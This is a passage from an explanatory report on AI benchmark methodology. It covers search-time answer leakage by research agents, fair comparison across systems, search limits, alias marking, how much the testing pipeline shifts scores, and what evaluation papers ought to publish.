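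Models also change their answers from run to run. Running open search twice would show how many gains and losses occur when the setup stays the same. The tester should report single attempts as well as any pass@3 score, which can hide this instability. The five runs allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one could look significant by chance. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison in advance, probably open against blocked search.

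Few papers do any of this. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

### Keeping the comparison fair between systems

Comparing two systems is harder than comparing two runs of one system, because the systems may search differently. Gemini found leaked answers to 60 of 100 medical exam questions, while another agent, Step Deep Research, found them for only nine. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* suggests that Step's search tool, which is more oriented towards Chinese sources, may be worse at finding English copies. Comparing the two agents' scores would therefore partly measure their access to the answers.

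*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends giving every agent the same closed set of sources, so that the agents differ only in their model or the way it reasons. In the fixed-pages run, all systems should use the same documents and search engine. In the live runs, testers should use one search service, block the same pages for every system, and run all the systems within a few days of each other, before new articles appear. They should compare systems only on incidents newer than every model's cutoff. Otherwise, one system may have an advantage because its model's training data covered the incident.

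The number of searches also needs a limit. If each search had an independent 3% chance of returning the source report, five searches would find it 14% of the time and 30 searches would find it 60% of the time. A system that searches more would therefore score higher on attribution even if it reasoned no better. But a low limit penalises a system designed to investigate at length, so it makes sense to report results at a low and a high limit.

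The number of attempts and the marking rule also have to match. With GPT-4o, AURA scores 63% when only its first choice counts, 73% when the right group can be either of its first two choices, and 93% when it only has to get the country right in either choice.

Before the first run, testers should list the aliases they will accept for each group. A system that finds the source report will tend to use that vendor's name for the group, while a closed-book system may use another vendor's. If only the source's name is accepted, the closed-book answer loses credit and the leak appears to raise the score more than it did.

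### How far the testing pipeline moves a score

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ran ten models on them. A benchmark's pipeline includes its prompts, model settings, marking rules and method of extracting answers. The audit found 15 recurring problems, any of which could change a model's score even if its ability stayed the same.

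They then reran the benchmarks with a common pipeline, in which aliases counted as correct but related groups did not. The table shows some of their attribution results as percentages.

| Model | CTIBench, exact name | CTIBench, aliases and related groups count | CTIBench, common pipeline | AthenaBench, original pipeline | AthenaBench, common pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 | 94 | 82 | 47 | 42 |
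| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 86 | 70 | 33 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 70 | 38 | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6 | 32 | 62 | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 | 20 | 26 | 50 | 7 | 22 |

Qwen3.6 beat Gemma 4 by 36 points under CTIBench's lenient rule but lost by 30 with the common pipeline. Llama 3.3 scored 0% on AthenaBench with the original pipeline and 18% with the common one, while Alam and colleagues had reported 26% for the same model. Differences this large could easily hide a 15-point gain from leakage or be mistaken for one.

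Some of the other effects were even larger. RedSage-Bench stopped Qwen3.6 at its first line break, before it gave an answer. Removing that limit raised the model's score from 0% to 85.9%. SecEval allowed five tokens for an answer, fewer than GPT-5.4's service would accept, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

These are extreme cases, and each affected one model. Changing the rule for extracting answers affected eight models, by a median of only 1.3 points. Still, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark when the audit switched to the common pipeline. That pipeline is one reasonable choice among several, so its scores aren't necessarily the true ones.

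In the five-run experiment, a pipeline fault that affects every run equally will partly cancel out when the runs are compared, so the dangerous faults are those that affect some runs more than others. For example, search may make answers longer, so that a program looking for the group's name on the last line misses it more often. The tester would then wrongly conclude that search had made attribution worse.

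Unanswered cases can cause a similar error. In the audit, Gemma 4 gave two usable answers to 1,000 questions on one CTIBench task. Both were right, so it scored 100% with unusable answers excluded and 0.2% with them counted as wrong. Suppose a closed-book system answers 20 of 30 threat cases and gets 10 right, while open search lets it answer all 30 and get 15 right. Both runs score 50% if unanswered cases are excluded, but over all 30 cases the closed-book run scores 33% and the open-search run scores 50%.

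Published descriptions often leave out the settings that would reveal these problems. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks and couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge leakage only if a paper gives enough detail about the test and the documents behind it. At a minimum, the authors should publish:

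- The search settings for every run, including the search service, date filters, blocked sites, limits on searches and any other way of reaching the internet.
- The dates on which someone captured the evidence, a vendor first published a report, the testers saved the documents and the system took the test.
- The exact version and knowledge cutoff of every model involved. This includes models that prepared the questions, rewrote searches or marked answers. In AURA, GPT-4o also turned the test reports into the structured input.
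- The documents they excluded, the reason for each exclusion and the method they used to look for copies.
- The prompts, the number of attempts, the accepted aliases and the treatment of unanswered cases.
- The search logs, with queries, result snippets and the text of every page the system opened. Commercial research agents often show only a summary and a list of links, which isn't enough to check what the model read. Public logs can also leak the test to later systems, as Han and colleagues warn, so authors may need to give them to reviewers first and publish them once they retire the test.
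- The results before and after exclusions, with the outcome of each case. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) sets a good example by releasing the raw scores of all 19 models on every item, which lets others recompute its results without running the models again. For the invented threat test, the authors would report that blocking the source reports lowered the score from 22 to 17, and list the six answers that became wrong and the one that became right.
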